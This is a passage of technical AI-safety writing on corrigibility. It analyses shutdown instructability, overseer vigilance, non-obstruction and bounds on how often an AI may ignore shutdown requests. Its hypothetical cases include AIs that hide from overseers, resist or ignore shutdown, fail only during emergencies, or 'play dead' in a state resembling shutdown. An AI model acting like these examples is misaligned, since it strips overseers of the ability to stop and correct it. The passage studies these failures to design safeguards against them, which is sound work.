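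The formal definition treats this robot differently depending on when the owner can first make a request. Suppose the first chance comes as the robot heads for the roses. What the owner sees implies a loss of 50, but they say nothing because they haven't had time to react. This is a lapse of vigilance, so the robot fails the condition that it ensure the owner's vigilance. It could pass by announcing its plan and waiting ten seconds.

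Vigilance doesn't help if the owner's first chance to act comes after the roses are gone. As in the drained marsh example, the robot meets both conditions of Theorem 14, and only caution rules it out.

Speed is also a problem for definitions that allow a delay. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study AI systems that eventually reach a shutdown state they can't leave. The researchers acknowledge that such a system could resist shutdown for a while, which shutdown instructability forbids. Designers could tighten the definition, for example by counting only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment, but that is far too long for the gardener.

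The same robot might pass with a different overseer, such as a monitoring program that reacts in a tenth of a second. Carey and Everitt accept this and call shutdown instructability "explicitly a joint property of the agent and human". In Nayebi's design, the assistant waits for approval regardless of how rational the overseer is, because its scoring rewards waiting for its own sake. Waiting is therefore a property of the assistant alone, although the overseer must still be vigilant to benefit from it.

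### How much of the theorem is built into vigilance

In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, Ryan Carey argued that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee needs. Corrigibility would require the AI not to manipulate anyone, whereas his definition requires the overseer to keep requesting shutdown when they are in danger. The gardener example supports his argument, because the gardener manipulates nobody and still does harm.

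However, the new condition, vigilance, is very close to non-obstruction, the conclusion it helps to prove. Both compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down, and both use the overseer's own utility. The proof that obedience and vigilance are enough for non-obstruction is therefore very short.

Restricting the theorem to vigilance-preserving changes also excludes Turner's exception without resolving it. Suppose the gardener's actual owner is glad to be rid of the roses. This owner never needs to stop the robot, so they are vigilant. An owner who loved the roses would be too slow to save them, but the theorem doesn't cover replacing the first owner with the second, because that change doesn't preserve vigilance. The robot therefore counts as non-obstructive for every change the theorem covers, although it is as fast as before.

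The opposite direction of the theorem is less trivial. Non-obstruction concerns averages, so an AI could make up for an occasional lapse with benefits at other times, like the chatbot that left its tired user with an average of 0.79. The definitions alone don't imply that such compensation must fail for some goal, so Carey and Everitt had to construct a goal for which it does.

The part about obedience depends even less on how vigilance is defined. The case of an overseer who always asks for shutdown is enough to establish it, and that overseer is vigilant whatever the AI does.

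The theorem also makes it easier to check an AI. Testing non-obstruction directly would mean considering every goal the overseer might have had. According to the theorem, it is enough to check that the AI is obedient and that the overseer is vigilant under their actual goal. The charge of circularity is therefore fair against the claim that vigilance and obedience are sufficient, but much weaker against the claim that they are necessary, which is the claim Dennis's conjecture is about.

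### Collman's dilemma about competence

Turner's definition has no condition like vigilance, so whether an AI meets it depends on how well pol(P) pursues P. Collman argued that this dependence causes problems whether or not one assumes overseers are competent.

Suppose the definition of non-obstruction assumes a flawless overseer. An overseer can score 20 without the AI. The AI raises this to 60 for anyone who makes 200 correct choices in a row, but leaves them with nothing after a single error. A flawless overseer gets 60, so the AI counts as non-obstructive. A real overseer who errs on 1% of choices gets all 200 right only about 13% of the time, so their expected score is about 8. Collman compared such overseers to people walking a knife edge between chasms, whom the AI could blame for falling.

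If pol(P) includes people's real mistakes, the AI has to preserve whatever those mistakes would have achieved for each goal, as it did with the hairstyle utopia.

Collman tried a compromise in which the AI would have to do at least as well for each goal as people could do without it if they knew everything it knows. This would remove the AI's reason to hide useful information. But he came to doubt any rule that assumes people have abilities they lack. An AI that assumed people shared its knowledge might leave an unlabelled bottle of poison in the kitchen, because nobody who knew what was in it would drink it.

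Turner replied that if people pursued a goal badly enough, even a corrigible AI wouldn't get them a good result. That may be true of people who do everything badly, but people who can't plan well can often still see that something is going wrong, and stopping the AI may be all they need to do.

Carey and Everitt's definition requires only this narrower skill. In their model, the expected utility of letting the AI continue can include the effects of everything the overseer would do later, including their mistakes. If shutdown would leave the overseer of the 200 choices with a utility of 20, a vigilant overseer stops the AI before making any of the choices, because continuing has an expected utility of only 8. An overseer who can't make 200 correct choices can therefore still be vigilant, as long as they act on the evidence that they can't.

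### What vigilance demands

Even this skill can be impossible for an overseer to exercise, because the definition uses their actual utility function, which they may not know. In Collman's earlier example, an overseer can't tell whether their goal is P or Q. Suppose the AI is about to explain a plan that would raise the score for P from 40 to 90 but lower the score for Q from 100 to 99.

If the model gives the overseer goal Q, vigilance requires them to stop the AI before it explains, because 99 is less than 100. But they have no reason to do this, given what they know. If the model instead treats the goal as random, with P and Q equally likely, they can let the AI explain and still be vigilant, because 94.5 is more than 70.

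This helps with Collman's objection that non-obstruction forbids good advice. Changing the second model into the first makes a vigilant overseer no longer vigilant, so the theorem doesn't require the AI to protect the one point that Q would lose. But this means classifying an overseer who behaves sensibly as inattentive.

An overseer who doesn't know their own utility function can still be sure of being vigilant by always asking for shutdown. A less drastic policy is to leave a margin for error. Suppose a factory manager estimates how much they would gain by letting an AI continue, and the estimate is never off by more than 2. If they stop the AI whenever the estimate is below 2, they never miss a shutdown request they should have made, but they sometimes stop work that would have been worth nearly 4.

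Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm in which the AI pursues any objective its designers choose, but considers only policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. By definition, the algorithm returns such a policy if one exists. However, two of the three constraints refer to the overseer's true utility function, so designers can't apply them directly unless they have that function. If they had it, they could tell the AI to maximise it, and would have much less need to give the AI instructions. Carey and Everitt concede that an algorithm that needs the function would not be a satisfactory solution, because a corrigible AI is supposed to help people even if its own utility function is wrong.

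Their results about earlier designs have the same problem. They prove that utility indifference can produce an AI that obeys the requests it actually receives and meets the other two conditions. They prove a stronger result for causal indifference, a variant in which the AI prepares for a shutdown request but disregards its own influence on whether one comes. Both proofs assume that an indifferent AI ensures vigilance. That is a large assumption, because an AI with no incentive to influence the request may also have no incentive to tell the overseer what they need to know.

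Some methods might encourage vigilance without requiring full knowledge of anyone's values. Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training an AI to describe the consequences of its plans in detail, and using interpretability tools, which examine an AI's internal workings, to detect lies. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1. They leave to later work the question of when such methods come close enough to keep people safe in practice.

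### A version of the theorem that allows small failures

The following version of the theorem, which is not in Carey and Everitt's paper but uses the same model, shows roughly how close is close enough. It needs a limit on the stakes, so suppose that for every goal in the set, the best and worst outcomes differ by at most B. Let d be the probability that the overseer fails to make a request that vigilance requires. Let q be the probability that the AI would keep running if something made the overseer ask it to stop.

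1. If the AI shuts down, the overseer gets exactly what they would get under shutdown, so they lose nothing.
2. If continuing is at least as good as shutdown on the overseer's evidence, they lose nothing on average by continuing.
3. A loss can therefore arise only if shutdown would be better on their evidence and the AI keeps running. Either the overseer failed to ask, which has probability d, or they asked and the AI ignored them, which has probability at most q.
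4. In each of these cases they lose at most B.

The expected loss compared with shutdown is therefore limited:

E[U₀] − E[U] ≤ B(d + q).

The same limit applies after any vigilance-preserving change to another goal in the set. Such a change can't create new lapses, so d doesn't rise. A new pattern of requests can't raise disobedience above q, because q already covers requests the overseer would not normally make.

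There is also a result in the other direction. Suppose designers will tolerate an expected loss of at most e for each goal. Consider an overseer who always asks for shutdown, gets 0 if the AI obeys and loses B if it doesn't. Their expected loss is Bq, so the AI stays within the tolerance only if

q ≤ e/B.

We can bound d by considering a similar overseer, who makes requests exactly as the real one does but loses B if the AI keeps running after an observation that called for shutdown, and gets 0 otherwise. If the AI always continues unless someone stops it, this overseer loses at least Bd, so d is also at most e/B.

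The guarantee holds if d + q is at most e/B, and fails if d or q alone is more than e/B. If neither is more than e/B but their sum is, the loss could be more than e but not more than 2e.

### How nearly perfect obedience has to be

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, so B = 100, and designers will accept an expected loss of e = 0.2, which matches the 98% margin for a goal with a baseline of 10. Then e/B is 0.002, or one in 500.

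If the overseer is perfectly vigilant, an AI that would ignore one request in 500 is acceptable. If the overseer fails to make a needed request once in a thousand occasions, the AI can ignore one request in a thousand and still be sure to pass. An overseer who always asks would lose a full point if the AI ignored one request in a hundred, five times the loss the designers allow.

The AI therefore no longer has to obey perfectly, but it must still obey at least 99.8% of the time. Turner's counterexamples still fail if the set includes the overseer who always asks. The AI in hiding and the empowering AI that nobody can switch off would ignore every request, so with either one this overseer would lose all 100 points.

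It takes both a tolerance and a limit on the stakes to relax the original requirement. If designers tolerate no loss at all, q has to be 0 even when B is tiny. If they tolerate a loss of 0.2 but put no limit on the stakes, the permitted rate of disobedience shrinks towards zero:

| Largest possible loss (B) | Disobedience allowed if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 request in 500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
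| 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| No limit | None |

In Carey and Everitt's model, each goal has a best and a worst outcome, but no single limit covers all the goals, so their proof can use penalties of any size.

One could impose a limit by rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 100. The user with headaches, who got 1 from an ordinary evening and lost 1,000 when the chatbot ignored them, has a range of 1,001. Their expected loss of 0.1 becomes about 0.01 on the new scale, so the chatbot passes. But rescaling also shrinks the numbers for everything else this user cares about. If a chatbot made every evening 1 unit worse than shutdown, the user's loss would be only 0.1 on the new scale, which is also within the tolerance.

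The approximate version is more realistic for AI systems that choose their outputs partly at random. Gunter and colleagues point out that a language model usually gives every possible output some probability, however small. Under the exact theorem, any such system that could refuse a shutdown request would be obstructive. Gunter and colleagues therefore let a safe system fail with a small probability.

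The closest published result is Theorem 2 in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It concerns an assistant that has learned its scoring system imperfectly and doesn't always choose the best action. The assistant fails if it acts or turns itself off without waiting for approval, lies, or has an avoidable impact. The probability of failure is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in learning and in choosing, and C is smaller if the weights in the scoring system are further apart. If the overseer is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, the overseer's expected utility is at least −B times the probability of failure. This matches the limit above with d = 0, because Nayebi assumes vigilance and allows only the assistant to fail.

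The theorem may require errors to be very small. With the weights of 11, 7, 6, 5 and 1 from the earlier example, C is at least 7/3, so the theorem guarantees a failure rate of one in 500 only if ε is below about 0.0009. Multiplying all the weights by ten would make C ten times smaller, but it would also make any mistake about honesty or deference count ten times as much.

Nayebi also shows that good results can make up for failures. If the overseer expects to gain g when nothing goes wrong, they don't lose overall as long as the probability of failure is at most g/(B + g). With g = 50 and B = 100, the assistant could fail up to a third of the time. For the overseer who always asks for shutdown, g is 0, so the probability of failure must be 0. The demand for near-perfect obedience comes from overseers like this, who gain nothing that could offset a refusal.

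Designers could also test whether an AI meets a limit of one in 500. If it obeyed about 1,500 independent test requests in a row, they could be 95% confident that its rate of disobedience was below that limit. No finite number of tests could establish that the rate was exactly zero.

The tests would have to resemble the situations where the AI will work. Gunter and colleagues prove limits on how quickly the chance of failing to shut down can rise as conditions change, but they describe an exception they call playing dead, in which a small change creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but the AI can leave. An AI that reliably shut down before the change might enter this state instead and never shut down.

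An AI's average rate of disobedience can also be low even if its failures all happen at the worst time. Suppose an AI obeys every ordinary request but ignores all requests during an emergency that has a one in 500 chance of occurring. Its overall rate of disobedience is 0.002, so it passes, but an overseer who needed to stop it in the emergency couldn't, and would lose all of the 100 points at stake. Designers could exclude this AI by applying the limit separately to each situation the overseer might observe, because its rate of disobedience during the emergency is 100%.
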